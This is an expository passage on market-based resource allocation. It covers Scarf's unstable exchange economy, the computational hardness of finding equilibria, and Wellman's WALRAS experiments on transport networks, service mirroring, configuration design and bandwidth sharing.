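Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, ended economists' hope that tâtonnement always reaches an equilibrium. His economy is the same as the three programs except that each agent needs its two goods in equal amounts. A's utility is min(x1, x2), the smaller of its processor time and its memory, so extra memory is useless to it without extra processor time.

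A's income is 10·p1, and it buys 10·p1/(p1 + p2) units of each good. Adding up all three programs and subtracting the 10 units available gives the excess demands:

- processor time: z1 = 10·[p3/(p1 + p3) − p2/(p1 + p2)]
- memory: z2 = 10·[p1/(p1 + p2) − p3/(p2 + p3)]
- bandwidth: z3 = 10·[p2/(p2 + p3) − p1/(p1 + p3)]

Equal prices are still the only equilibrium, and each program then gets 5 units of each good it uses. But at prices of 1, 2 and 4, the excess demands are 1.33, −3.33 and 1.33. Bandwidth is the most overpriced good, yet demand for it still exceeds supply, so the auctioneer raises its price further. The high price gives C, which owns the bandwidth, enough income to keep 8 of its 10 units. If the goods were gross substitutes, the most overpriced good could not be in excess demand.

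Suppose the auctioneer adjusts prices continuously, each at a rate equal to its excess demand. Two quantities then never change. The sum of squared prices, p1² + p2² + p3², changes at the rate 2·(p1·z1 + p2·z2 + p3·z3), which is zero by Walras's law. For the other quantity, the product p1·p2·p3, divide each excess demand by its price to get that price's growth rate:

- z1/p1 = 10·(p3² − p2²)/D
- z2/p2 = 10·(p1² − p3²)/D
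- z3/p3 = 10·(p2² − p1²)/D

with D = (p1 + p2)(p2 + p3)(p3 + p1). The three growth rates add up to zero. A product grows at the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so this one stays constant.

If the prices start at 1, 2 and 4, the sum of their squares stays at 21 and their product stays at 8. The prices are equal at equilibrium, and equal prices whose squares sum to 21 are about 2.65 each, with a product of about 18.5. The prices can therefore never reach the equilibrium, and they circle it forever.

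Adjusting in rounds is worse, because each round moves the prices further from equal, however small α is. A round multiplies the product of the prices by three factors of the form 1 + α·(growth rate). The factors average 1, so their product is below 1 unless they are all equal. Meanwhile the sum of the squared prices rises by α²·(z1² + z2² + z3²). Goktas and colleagues describe the path as an outward spiral. Fixing one price stopped the cycles in the original economy, but it does not help here, since Scarf showed that the other two prices still never settle.

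WALRAS also fails on this economy, but in a different way. The formula for z1/p1 shows that whether processor time is short depends only on the other two prices. With memory at 2 and bandwidth at 4, processor time is short at any price. Total demand is 11.33 units at a price of 1, 11.67 at a price of 4 and still 10.19 at a price of 100, because each rise makes A richer and A keeps more of its own stock. The auction's binary search therefore finds no clearing price and ends at the top of its range. If the auctions run in the order processor time, memory, bandwidth, the memory price also goes to the top of its range. Both prices drop to the bottom in the next round and return to the top in the round after that. Something similar may explain the runs that Cheng and Wellman saw stop without clearing the markets.

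Scarf admitted that this example is extreme. He gave others with smooth preferences and less lopsided endowments, and concluded that instability "is a relatively common phenomenon". Instability can also occur with human traders. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports laboratory markets based on Scarf's economy, where people traded in a double auction without waiting for equilibrium. Average prices converged or orbited as the model predicted, and the orbits went in the predicted direction.

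### Why checking each agent separately is not enough

Requiring every agent to have a well-behaved utility function does not rule out such cases. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, from the early 1970s, shows that even if every agent maximises a smooth, concave utility function, total excess demand can have practically any shape, provided that it is continuous, obeys Walras's law and depends only on price ratios. Cheng and Wellman note that stronger restrictions on individual agents usually don't help. For example, even if doubling an agent's income must double all its purchases, total excess demand can still have almost any shape.

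The theorem alone does not determine whether an equilibrium is stable, because stability also depends on how prices change (*Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement*, 2011). But it does provide a huge range of economies in which to look for counterexamples to a price rule. In *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, Saari (1985) proved that for every step-by-step rule that uses a finite amount of information from total excess demand, there is an exchange economy, even with only two goods, in which the rule fails to find an equilibrium.

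Rules that use more information converge more reliably. Newton-type methods use the response of every excess demand to every price, and according to *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (2025), Stephen Smale's 1976 version converges from almost all starting points. Simon and Saari (1978), in *Effective Price Mechanisms*, showed that no rule can guarantee convergence with substantially less information. General reliability therefore requires roughly the central table of responses that Ygge and Akkermans's auctioneers collect and that WALRAS was built to avoid.

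The gross substitutes condition lets a designer test one module at a time. If every agent's own demand satisfies the condition, total demand does too, so the designer can admit a module that someone else wrote after checking only that module. But the test excludes any program that needs memory and processor time together in fixed amounts, and such programs are a main reason for pricing many goods at once. The other known restrictions concern how agents relate to each other, for example that all have the same preferences or all own goods in the same proportions, so a designer can't check them one module at a time.

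### How hard equilibria are to compute

Complexity theory sets limits on cleverer algorithms too, including centralised ones. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. A PPAD problem always has a solution, for much the same reason that a path through a maze with one known end must have another, but the path may be exponentially long. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists.

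Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis (2012), in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, settled how hard it is to compute an equilibrium in the CES economies that Cheng and Wellman had simulated. For any fixed ρ below −1, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Earlier work had already given fast algorithms for ρ of −1 and above. All six of Cheng and Wellman's economies with ρ strictly between −1 and −2 reached equilibrium, which is consistent with the hardness result because that result concerns the worst cases, not random economies. Chen and colleagues also proved hardness for any family of utilities that can produce a market where some good isn't in surplus and demand for it rises with its own price, provided that agents who treat goods as interchangeable can also trade. Processor time in Scarf's economy is such a good.

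Settling for approximate equilibrium prices does not always make them easier to find. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers with fixed budgets whose total value is the sum of their values for each good. The value of each good rises with quantity in straight-line segments that get flatter. For example, a program might value its first 4 units of memory at 2 each and further units at nothing. For such buyers, finding prices at which every good clears to within any fraction below 1/11 of its supply is PPAD-complete. The paper reports that later work raised the threshold to 1/9.

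The proof builds logic circuits out of markets. Each variable in a circuit becomes a good, with a high price standing for 1 and a price near zero standing for 0. Two buyers are enough to make a NOT gate. The clearing prices give a solution to the circuit. Many of the buyers purchase a fixed amount of one good and spend the rest of their money on another. Raising the first good's price leaves them less money for the second, so the goods are not gross substitutes.

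Finding an equilibrium might still be easier if each agent accepts a bundle that is nearly the best it can afford. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of such markets, the problem is hard at some constant level of approximation if and only if the "PCP-for-PPAD" conjecture holds. This open conjecture is roughly that satisfying most of the constraints in a PPAD problem is as hard as satisfying them all.

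Price adjustment has a limit that doesn't depend on beliefs about PPAD. In 2010, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that no process that sets new prices from past prices and past excess demands works quickly in every market. Here, working quickly means getting all excess demands below a given fraction of supply within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of goods. The result holds even when utilities are strictly concave and demand responds gently to prices. WALRAS agents send curves instead of single quantities, but a moderate number of points can approximate a curve, so the limit probably applies to WALRAS too.

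### Where computation is fast

Fixed budgets change the picture a great deal. Suppose each of Scarf's three programs receives 10 units of money instead of a stock of goods, and the system sells 10 units of each resource. A buys 10/(p1 + p2) units of processor time and the same amount of memory. The excess demand for processor time is 10/(p1 + p2) + 10/(p1 + p3) − 10, which is minus the slope, in the direction of p1, of the function

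F(p) = 10·(p1 + p2 + p3) − 10·ln(p1 + p2) − 10·ln(p2 + p3) − 10·ln(p3 + p1).

The other two excess demands are minus the slopes of F in the directions of p2 and p3. F is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point where all three prices are 1. Tâtonnement with small steps always moves downhill on F, so it can't circle. The programs still need their goods in the same proportions as before, so the orbits in Scarf's economy came from incomes that moved with prices.

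In the table, "fast" means that some polynomial-time algorithm exists, not necessarily tâtonnement. The entries for agents that trade what they own draw on Chen and colleagues, Deligkas and colleagues, and the survey in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025).

| Agents' preferences | Agents trade what they own | Agents have fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | fast | fast |
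| CES, ρ from −1 to 0 | fast | fast |
| CES, ρ below −1 | PPAD-complete | fast |
| Fixed proportions | PPAD-hard | fast |
| Sums of straight-line segments | PPAD-hard | PPAD-complete |

The drawback of fixed budgets is that the designer has to decide how much money each agent gets, and an agent no longer earns anything by giving up a resource that others need more.

Price adjustment still has trouble with some of the fast cases. If agents value goods linearly, so that each unit is worth the same as the last, an agent spends all its money on whichever good offers the most value per unit of price. A tiny price change can then switch its entire demand to another good, and tâtonnement hovers near the equilibrium without settling on it. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* adjusts prices using a prediction of the next imbalance between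 supply and demand instead of the current one. To reach an error ε, it needs on the order of 1/√ε rounds instead of 1/ε. For an error of 0.0001, that is about 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the paper's tests, it took about a quarter as many rounds as rival methods. Once the prices are close enough, a final calculation turns them into the exact equilibrium. Including this step, the method ran 10 to 100 times faster than a standard solver.

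### Rules that work on Scarf's economy

Prediction also stops prices from orbiting. Goktas and colleagues use a rule with two stages per round. The auctioneer first computes trial prices in the usual way and asks for demands at those prices. It then adjusts the original prices using the excess demands from the trial. When prices are circling, the trial prices lie a little further along the circle, and the direction of movement there, applied from the original prices, points slightly inwards.

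In Scarf's economy with prices near 1 and α = 0.1, ordinary tâtonnement increases the distance from equal prices by about 9% a round, while a simple additive version of the two-stage rule reduces it by about 8%. Each good's price still depends only on that good's excess demands, so one auction per good is enough, but the rule needs twice as many messages.

Goktas and colleagues' version of the process updates prices by multiplication and keeps each one between 0 and 1. They call it the first such rule in discrete rounds to converge in Scarf's economy. It also converged in all their simulations, which had 500 or 1,000 goods and 600 to 1,000 consumers and included economies with fixed proportions, for which finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. They searched for a suitable step size before each set of runs. Their guarantee of speed holds only if excess demand does not change too abruptly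 along the path the prices take, which is hard to check before running the process. Because of this condition, the result does not contradict Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's limit.

Another remedy is to let agents trade before prices settle. Negishi describes one such process, which Hirofumi Uzawa named after Francis Edgeworth. Agents trade only if someone gains and nobody loses, so no one's utility ever falls. Since utilities can't rise forever, the process tends to settle. The final allocation depends on who traded what along the way, so it generally differs from the equilibrium that tâtonnement would find from the same endowments.

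*Walrasian non-tâtonnement* (2026) models a sheep market with no auctioneer, where pairs of traders set prices by bargaining. The three programs' goods have to move in a ring, so they could not start trading in pairs unless one program accepted a good only to pass it on. Otherwise, the system would have to arrange a three-way swap.

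## How does it solve a transport problem?

Wellman tried the method on the multicommodity flow problem, in which several loads of cargo must move through a network at the lowest total cost, and each link's cost per unit rises with its traffic. He took the network and cost figures from Harker's *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks* (1988), which models traffic where some shippers cooperate and others act for themselves.

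The network has four locations. Locations 1 and 4 each have links to and from location 2. Location 3 receives cargo only from 2 and can send it on to 1 or 4. One shipper must move 10 units from 1 to 4, and another must move 10 units from 4 to 1. The first can use the route 1→2→4 or the detour 1→2→3→4, and the second can use 4→2→1 or the detour 4→2→3→1. Both detours use the link 2→3.

Moving cargo uses up a general transport resource, which stands for fuel, vehicles and labour. The amount needed to move x units is

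- x² + 20x on the outer links (1→2, 2→1, 2→4 and 4→2)
- 2x² + 5x on the links to and from location 3 (2→3, 3→4 and 3→1).

The links through location 3 cost little to use when empty, but their costs rise faster with traffic. The example only needs costs per unit that rise with traffic, and Wellman did not offer the quadratic formulas as a model of real freight. He also left out time, treated all cargo as alike, and let shippers split it into any fractions.

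The two shippers' problems mirror each other, so one number describes the whole allocation: y, the amount that each sends through location 3. The shared link then carries 2y, the links out of location 3 carry y each, and the direct links 2→4 and 2→1 carry 10 − y each. The first legs, 1→2 and 4→2, carry 10 whatever the shippers decide. Adding up the costs of all seven links gives

total cost = 1200 − 60y + 14y².

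The total is lowest, at about 1136, when y = 15/7, or about 2.14. A planner with all the cost functions could calculate this directly, but each agent in Wellman's markets has only some of the information.

### Shippers who pay the average cost

The goods are capacity on each of the seven links, plus the transport resource. In the simplest of Wellman's three designs, the only agents are the two shippers, who pay with their own stocks of the resource. They split the total cost of each link in proportion to their use, so the price of a unit of capacity is the link's average cost, which is x + 20 on an outer link and 2x + 5 on a link to or from location 3.

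Each shipper looks for its cheapest route, so it will use both routes only if they cost the same. Both include the same first leg, which drops out of the comparison. What remains is

30 − y = 6y + 10.

The left side is the average cost of the direct link when it carries 10 − y units. The right side is the average cost of the shared link, 4y + 5, plus that of the link out of location 3, 2y + 5. The solution is y = 20/7, or about 2.86 units. WALRAS found this allocation, which has a total cost of 1143.

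Bidding for one link at a time is awkward for a shipper because it needs a whole route. Wellman's shippers first compute the most a link could be worth to them, which is the cost of the cheapest route with the link closed minus the cost of the cheapest route with it free. At the equilibrium prices, the first shipper's cheapest route costs 57.14 per unit with 2→3 closed and 40.71 with 2→3 free. The difference, 16.43, equals the link's price, so the cheapest routes with and without the link cost the same and the shipper can split its cargo between them.

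Before equilibrium, however, a price-taking shipper would put all its cargo on the cheaper route. If nobody uses the detour, it costs 10 per unit and the direct link costs 30, so both shippers move all their cargo to the detour. The detour then costs 70 and the direct link 20, so both switch back. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, treats the same problem with 50 travellers and two roads. Its simplest remedy moves half of the travellers to the faster road, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. After the fourth move, 30 travellers use one road and 20 the other, and both trips take the same time.

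Wellman's shippers avoid the swings by spending only income they have not already committed, and only on the extra cargo that one more link would let them move. At the start no single link would let them deliver any cargo, so they also submit some low offers to get trade going. He called these details rather arbitrary and did not claim that they would work for a broad class of problems. The convergence proof for WALRAS does not cover this case, because the links along a route are complements. For example, capacity on 3→4 is useless to the first shipper without capacity on 2→3.

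### Why average cost misleads the shippers

Transport researchers call one of the two allocations a *user equilibrium*, in which each shipper minimises its own cost, given what it pays for shared links. The other is a *system equilibrium*, in which the cargo moves as if a single planner were minimising the total cost. The shippers-only market reaches the user equilibrium, which costs about 7 units more than the system equilibrium.

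At that point both routes cost a shipper 27.14 per unit beyond the first leg, but they add different amounts to the total cost. One more unit on the direct link adds 34.29, because it raises the cost of the 7.14 units already there. One more unit on the detour adds 44.29. Moving a small amount of cargo from the detour to the direct link would therefore reduce the total by 10 per unit, but no shipper has a reason to move it, since the prices are equal. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision maker an externality. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) traces the recognition that selfish choices can waste resources in this way back at least to Arthur Pigou in 1920.

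Wellman attributes the waste to the shared link, where each shipper in effect subsidises the other's extra use, but price-taking also contributes. The first shipper is alone on 3→4, so it bears all the congestion there, and it overlooks this because it takes prices as fixed. If each shipper allowed for the effect of its own cargo on average costs, each would send 2.5 units through location 3 and the total cost would be 1137.5. So about three quarters of the excess cost comes from price-taking and one quarter from the harm the shippers do to each other. The distinction fades with many small shippers because, as Wellman notes, each one's effect on costs shrinks and the outcome approaches the user equilibrium.

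### Carriers who charge the marginal cost

The classic cure is to give the shared resource an owner who gains from using it well. Wellman added seven producers, called carriers, one for each link. A carrier buys the transport resource, sells capacity on its link, and chooses its output q to maximise profit. For the carrier on 1→2, the profit is

p·q − p0·(q² + 20q),

where p is the price of capacity on the link and p0 the price of the resource. The best output is q = (p − 20·p0)/(2·p0). If the resource costs 1 and capacity costs 40, the carrier supplies exactly 10 units. A profit-maximising carrier expands until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so the price of each link equals its marginal cost. That is 2x + 20 on an outer link and 4x + 5 on a link to or from location 3.

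The shippers compare routes as before, but with the new prices:

40 − 2y = 12y + 10.

This gives y = 15/7, which also minimises total cost. When both shippers send slightly more through location 3, the total changes by twice the difference between the two sides of this equation, so it stops falling exactly where the two routes cost the same. The carriers have only their own cost functions, and the shippers have none.

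The same equations give every price, which allows a check against the prices that WALRAS found:

| Link | Average cost, from the equations | Average cost, WALRAS | Marginal cost, from the equations | Marginal cost, WALRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 and 4→2 | 30.00 | 30.0 | 40.00 | 40.0 |
| 2→4 and 2→1 | 27.14 | 27.1 | 35.71 | 35.7 |
| 2→3 | 16.43 | 16.3 | 22.14 | 22.1 |
| 3→4 and 3→1 | 10.71 | 10.7 | 13.57 | 13.6 |

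Only the average-cost price of the shared link is slightly off. WALRAS stops at a preset tolerance, which could explain a gap that small.

The outcome changed because of the carriers' pricing rule, not their presence alone. In his 1992 version of the experiment, Wellman also tested carriers that charged their average cost, and the market returned to the user equilibrium.

The search brought cargo movements within 10% of the right values after 36 bidding cycles and within 1% after 72. The nine agents each send about one bid per cycle, so this took roughly 320 and 650 bids respectively. The problem can be solved by hand in two lines of algebra.

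### Who gets the carriers' profit

Under marginal-cost pricing, the shippers spend 1514 in total, a third more than under average-cost pricing. The carriers use 1136 of this to move the cargo and keep 378 as profit. A carrier with costs of a·x² + b·x for x units charges 2a·x + b per unit and so makes a profit of a·x². The carriers on 1→2 and 4→2 make 100 each, so more than half the profit comes from links where the shippers have no choice of route and the price does not affect any decision.

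Wellman calls the profits rents on the congested links and returns them to the shippers, who each own half of every carrier and receive half of the profit as a dividend. Each shipper pays about 757 for transport and gets 189 back. The net cost of 568 is slightly lower than the 571 each would pay under average-cost pricing.

Without the dividend, both would be far worse off. Road tolls raise the same issue. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a 2006 result by Cole and co-authors for the case where tolls count as a real cost to drivers. Marginal-cost tolls then bring no improvement if the cost per driver on every road is a straight-line function of its traffic. Wellman's average costs are also straight-line functions, so his design depends on someone returning the money.

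It also matters that the money goes back in fixed shares, because a price-taking shipper then treats its dividend as income that does not depend on its choice of route. If each carrier instead refunded its customers in proportion to the capacity they bought, the net price of a unit would again be its average cost, and price-taking shippers that counted on the refund would return to sending 2.86 units.

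### Arbitrageurs who join links into routes

In the design with carriers, each shipper still has to know every link that might lie on one of its routes. That is four links in a four-location network, but could be most of the links in a large one. Wellman's last design removes this requirement by adding middlemen.

It adds a good for every pair of locations connected by a direct or indirect route. In this network that means all 12 ordered pairs, so the first shipper can buy transport from 1 to 4 as a single good. An arbitrageur produces transport from i to k by buying equal amounts of transport from i to j and from j to k. For example, one arbitrageur buys capacity on 2→3 and 3→4 and sells it as transport from 2 to 4, competing with the carrier on the direct link. Another buys capacity on 1→2 and transport from 2 to 4, from either the carrier or the first arbitrageur, and sells the combination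 to the first shipper.

Wellman creates an arbitrageur for each link i→j and each further location k that cargo can reach from j without passing through i again. This rule gives ten arbitrageurs in this network, but only four trade at equilibrium. The shippers no longer analyse the network. Each buys one kind of transport in exchange for the transport resource.

An arbitrageur has constant returns, so like other such producers in WALRAS it adjusts its activity gradually. The largest step that still lets it converge depends on the costs in the network. If the two arbitrageurs running the detours each handle y units, and the other markets clear between their moves, their profit per unit is the gap between the two route prices, 30 − 14y. If each starts from zero and adjusts its activity by 0.1 times this profit, its activity moves to 3, then 1.8, 2.28 and 2.09, and converges to about 2.14. The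 arbitrageurs then break even, and the allocation is the same optimum that the carriers reached without them. If each adjusts by 0.15 times the profit, its activity jumps to 4.5, where the loss is large enough to send it back to zero, and the cycle repeats.

| | Shippers only | With carriers | With carriers and arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Agents | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Goods each shipper trades | 5 | 5 | 2 |
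| Most goods any agent trades | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sent through location 3, per shipper | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Total cost | 1143 | 1136 | 1136 |

Keeping each agent simple requires many goods and agents, and their numbers grow with the network. With 100 locations and 400 links, the design with carriers needs 401 goods and 400 carriers. The design with arbitrageurs could need up to 9,901 goods, and up to 39,200 arbitrageurs in addition to the carriers. Wellman had the impression, but no precise results to confirm it, that the work needed to reach equilibrium depends heavily on the number of goods and much less on the number of agents. If so, the arbitrageurs increase the factor that matters more, the number of goods. He suggested that a designer could include only some of them, giving up the guarantee of an optimum in the hope that the results would get worse only gradually.

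The goods could also have been whole paths through the network. Kuwabara and Ishida treated each path as a separate resource in their 1992 work on a very similar task. Wellman found their results consistent with his, though they did not present their system as a competitive equilibrium. A shipper bidding for whole paths does not have to deal with complements, but a large network may contain an enormous number of paths.

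### How much the market achieved

The carriers cut the total cost from 1143 to 1136, or about 0.6%. The network leaves little room for a larger saving because the first legs cost 600 in any allocation, and even the shippers-only market achieves eight ninths of the saving that detours can offer over sending everything directly.

The system equilibrium can save more in other networks. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) starts from the bound that, when each link's cost per unit rises in a straight line with traffic, as here, the system equilibrium costs at least three quarters as much as the user equilibrium. An example of Pigou's reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Everyone picks the second road and spends an hour on it, but if half the drivers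 took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

Traffic can also get closer to the optimum without prices. Cheng and Jiang study drivers who follow a navigation app's advice as long as their route is nearly as fast as the best one. In a chain of ten copies of Pigou's two roads, accepting routes about 1% slower than the fastest available can cut everyone's travel time by 9%. The same approach would achieve little in Wellman's network. At the optimum, under average-cost pricing, the direct route costs 9.5% more than the detour, so shippers would have to accept that difference for a saving of 0.6%.

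Robert Gallager had already solved the same problem in 1977, with data in place of cargo, when he published a distributed algorithm that minimises total delay in a communication network. Each router computes how much delay a little more traffic to a destination would add through each neighbour, and shifts traffic towards the neighbours where it would add least. Wellman says his market with arbitrageurs behaves almost identically. The main difference is that Gallager's routers calculate marginal costs directly, whereas the carriers arrive at them by maximising profit.

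The market also shares the algorithm's weaknesses. In *A Practical Framework for Minimum-Delay Routing in Computer Networks*, Vutukury and Garcia-Luna-Aceves (1999) rejected Gallager's algorithm for real networks. All its routers must use one step size, and the right size depends on the traffic, which nobody knows in advance. The market shows the same sensitivity with the arbitrageurs' two step sizes, 0.1 and 0.15. Gallager's algorithm also converges slowly, so it suits only traffic that barely changes. The paper's method instead fixes a set of routes using long-term information and lets each router rebalance its traffic among them using recent local information.

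Marginal costs can also be equalised without a market. *Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (2026) derives the rule for internet traffic as a condition for the lowest total delay, before building a distributed method on prices. *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) applies it to automated cars that share roads with human drivers. Each automated car takes the path with the lowest sum of its own travel time and the delay it adds for others.

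The rule gets less reliable when users can't be split into fractions. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that marginal-cost tolls still make the best equilibrium optimal in this case, but the worst equilibrium can cost three times the optimum. In one small example, the tolls raise the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. Wellman lists indivisible cargo among the features that a realistic model would need. Rounding does little harm in his network, where sending 2 whole units each through location 3 costs 0.3 more than the optimum, but it may do more in other networks.

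Wellman's shippers also fall outside strict equilibrium theory. Each one's first priority is to ship as much as possible, up to 10 units, and its second is to keep the cost low. No utility function can represent a ranking in which the smallest extra shipment outweighs any saving, so, as Wellman acknowledges, the shippers-only model is not technically an instance of general equilibrium. If each shipper instead valued each of its first 10 units at 100 units of the resource, it would still ship all 10, because the route costs only 75.71 per unit at the marginal-cost equilibrium. The first welfare theorem would then apply to the market with carriers, but not to the shippers-only market, where prices don't come from a profit-maximising producer.

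In reply to the objection that the transport problem was already solved, Wellman says he chose it to illustrate a general way of designing distributed systems. Existing methods usually start from one global optimisation problem and then split it up. In his approach, the designer formulates the task in separate pieces from the beginning and can extend it by adding agents. For example, the second shipper in the market with arbitrageurs already buys transport from 4 to 1, so if someone builds a direct link, a new carrier can start selling in that auction without any change to the shipper's program. Producers that make the cargo could join in the same way. Wellman concedes that a specialised algorithm might well be faster for any one extension, but says that finding it would probably require a new analysis.

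In 1993, Wellman wrote that the method's advantages would remain speculative until applications had demonstrated its flexibility. Wellman (1997) still counted the transport market among tests on "simple problems", though by then he could also cite tests in engineering design and network information services.

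## What else did Wellman and his colleagues build with it?

The test in network information services reused most of the transport economy, with data in place of cargo. Mullen and Wellman wanted software agents to decide when a popular online service should have a mirror, a local copy that nearby users can reach without sending requests across the network. Their example was Blue-Skies, a University of Michigan service that sent out live weather images. A mirror cuts traffic, but it uses local disk space and processor time, and someone first has to send the whole collection to the new site.

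### Where to copy a weather service

The model has one internet site, which produces Blue-Skies, and two local sites, where the users are. Blue-Skies at each place is a separate good, since users want the images at their own site. The other goods are transport between sites and a basic network resource. One consumer agent stands for all the users at a local site, and it trades its stock of the resource for Blue-Skies. There are five kinds of producer. Carriers and transport arbitrageurs work as they did in the transport economy, and the other three are new:

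- **Manufacturers** make Blue-Skies, disk storage and processor access, at a cost per unit that rises with output.
- **Delivery arbitrageurs** buy Blue-Skies at one place, add transport, and sell it at another.
- **Mirror providers** either produce Blue-Skies at their own site from local resources or fetch it from elsewhere, whichever pays better.

Mullen and Wellman ran three experiments, changing which sources each site could use. They ran each one twice, first letting mirrors resell the service to the other site and then limiting them to their own users.

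| Site 1 can use | Site 2 can use | Outcome with resale | Outcome without resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror, internet | internet | both use the internet | site 1 mirrors, site 2 uses the internet |
| mirror, internet | mirror, internet | both use the internet | one site mirrors, the other uses the internet |
| mirror, internet | site 1, internet | site 1 mirrors and supplies site 2 | the system oscillates |

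In the first experiment, a resale mirror was not worthwhile because site 1 had nobody to sell to. A mirror for its own users was worthwhile at the costs Mullen and Wellman assumed, which suggests that the resale version was more expensive to run.

The oscillation in the third experiment came from site 1's effect on prices. When site 1 set up a mirror, traffic fell, and so did the price of bandwidth. Fetching the images from the internet then looked cheaper, so site 1 switched back, the price rose, and the mirror looked profitable again. Resale stopped the oscillation because site 2 bought from the mirror, which gave site 1 a reason to keep it.

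Mullen and Wellman blame price-taking, since in a network with only two sites, a site that ignores its own effect on prices makes large mistakes. They expected a bigger network to reduce the problem. But a mirror provider also has to get all its images from one source. If it could divide them between two sources, it might settle where both cost the same, as the shippers did with their two routes.

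An earlier version of the economy failed for another reason. It had separate goods for transport, internet and machine resources. When site 1 became a mirror, much of the transport resource had no other use, so its price fell to zero and the consumers who owned it lost that income. Mullen and Wellman solved the problem by merging the three resources into one.

### Working backwards from past demand

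Mullen and Wellman wrote every agent themselves, so they could calculate endowments and preferences that would leave each site with the 200 units of Blue-Skies its users had consumed in the past.

1. **Resources.** Making y units of Blue-Skies takes 0.01y² + 0.5y units of the resource, so the 400 units for both sites take 1,800. Delivery takes far more and brings the total to 170,800. The two sites are identical, so each consumer starts with half, or 85,400 units.
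2. **Prices.** In equilibrium, a producer's price equals its marginal cost. For Blue-Skies at the internet site this is 0.02 × 400 + 0.5, or 8.5 units of the resource. Transport adds 824.5, so a delivered unit costs 833.
3. **Preferences.** The consumers have CES utility functions with ρ = 1/2. In the form that Mullen and Wellman used, the ratio in which a consumer buys two goods equals the ratio of their weights divided by the square of the ratio of their prices. They assumed that each consumer keeps 16 units of the resource for other purposes. A ratio of 200 to 16 is 12.5, so the weight on Blue-Skies must be 12.5 × 833², or about 8.67 million times the weight on the resource.

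WALRAS then reached the planned outcome. The values 1/2 and 16 were arbitrary, and many others would have produced the same result. But the calculation requires the designer to know every producer's costs and to predict which sources the sites will use.

Blue-Skies was a first exercise for the University of Michigan Digital Library, a project that planned a network of specialised agents buying and selling information services. Mullen and Wellman warned that a working system could not reasonably reach a competitive equilibrium for every transaction. It would need other bidding protocols and periodic price adjustments.

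### Choosing parts from catalogues

The engineering test concerned configuration design, building a device by choosing one part from a catalogue for each function. In *Supporting mechatronic design via a distributed network of intelligent agents*, Birmingham, Dart and colleagues (1993) describe how this can go wrong when separate teams take turns. A product team wants a computer that uses less than five watts, and picks a processor and memory that use three watts and fail five times per million hours. A reliability team rejects the failure rate and substitutes a processor that brings the power to five watts. The product team then switches to a third processor, which returns the design to three watts and five failures.

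Companies often avoid such loops by giving each part a fixed share of the weight or the budget, but nobody knows the right shares until the design is partly done. In the market version, parts can trade their shares. The goods are resources, such as weight, power and money, and performance attributes, such as a motor's torque. A single consumer represents the end user, and its endowment is the most of each resource that the device may use. Each function has one producer, which uses resources to supply performance. It picks the catalogue part that earns the highest profit at current prices, or bids nothing if every part would lose money.

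Catalogue parts can keep a market from clearing because a producer cannot choose something between two listed parts. Suppose a catalogue offers a 2 kg motor that gives 4 units of torque and a 6 kg motor that gives 9. If a unit of torque sells for 1, the heavy motor is more profitable when weight costs less than 1.25 per kilogram, and the light motor is more profitable when weight costs more. If the rest of the economy leaves 4 kg for the motor at a price of 1.25, no price clears the market for weight. Demand is 2 kg too high just below 1.25 and 2 kg too low just above it.

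WALRAS did produce sets of parts for some simple problems. Wellman (1995), in *A computational market model for distributed configuration design*, reports that it found good designs fairly quickly, but with no guarantee of finding the best one. Birmingham and colleagues hoped at most for local optima, designs that small changes cannot improve. They were also considering a hybrid, in which a market for a smoothed version of the problem would set an upper limit on the value of any real design, and a search through actual parts could use that limit to discard options.

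### Bandwidth that clients can save for later

Network bandwidth divides smoothly, which suits the theory much better. *A Market-Based Approach to Allocating QoS for Multimedia Applications* (Yamaki, Wellman and Ishida, 1996) uses WALRAS to divide it among the users of FreeWalk, a virtual meeting place. Each participant appears in a shared three-dimensional space as a pyramid with live video on one face, and distant participants look small. FreeWalk had no way to give more bandwidth to people in conversation than to someone wandering alone.

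Yamaki and colleagues included future bandwidth as a good alongside current bandwidth. If only current bandwidth were traded, the wanderer would have nothing to buy with its spare bandwidth, and so no reason to sell it. They also separated bandwidth from quality of service, the picture and sound quality that participants care about. Each user's program, called a client, is a consumer. The producers turn bandwidth into quality, and each extra unit of bandwidth adds less quality than the one before.

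The market runs again at every time step. Clients use the current bandwidth they bought, and their holdings of future bandwidth determine their next endowments. In the simulation, three clients shared 30 units of bandwidth per step, and each planned ten steps ahead. With equal shares, each client has 10 units for the current step and 90 for the next nine. Suppose a client sells current bandwidth to raise its future holding from 90 to 120. At the next step, the system adds 10 units, the client's equal share of the newly available step, for a total of 130. It makes a tenth of this, 13 units, available at once and keeps 117 for the future.

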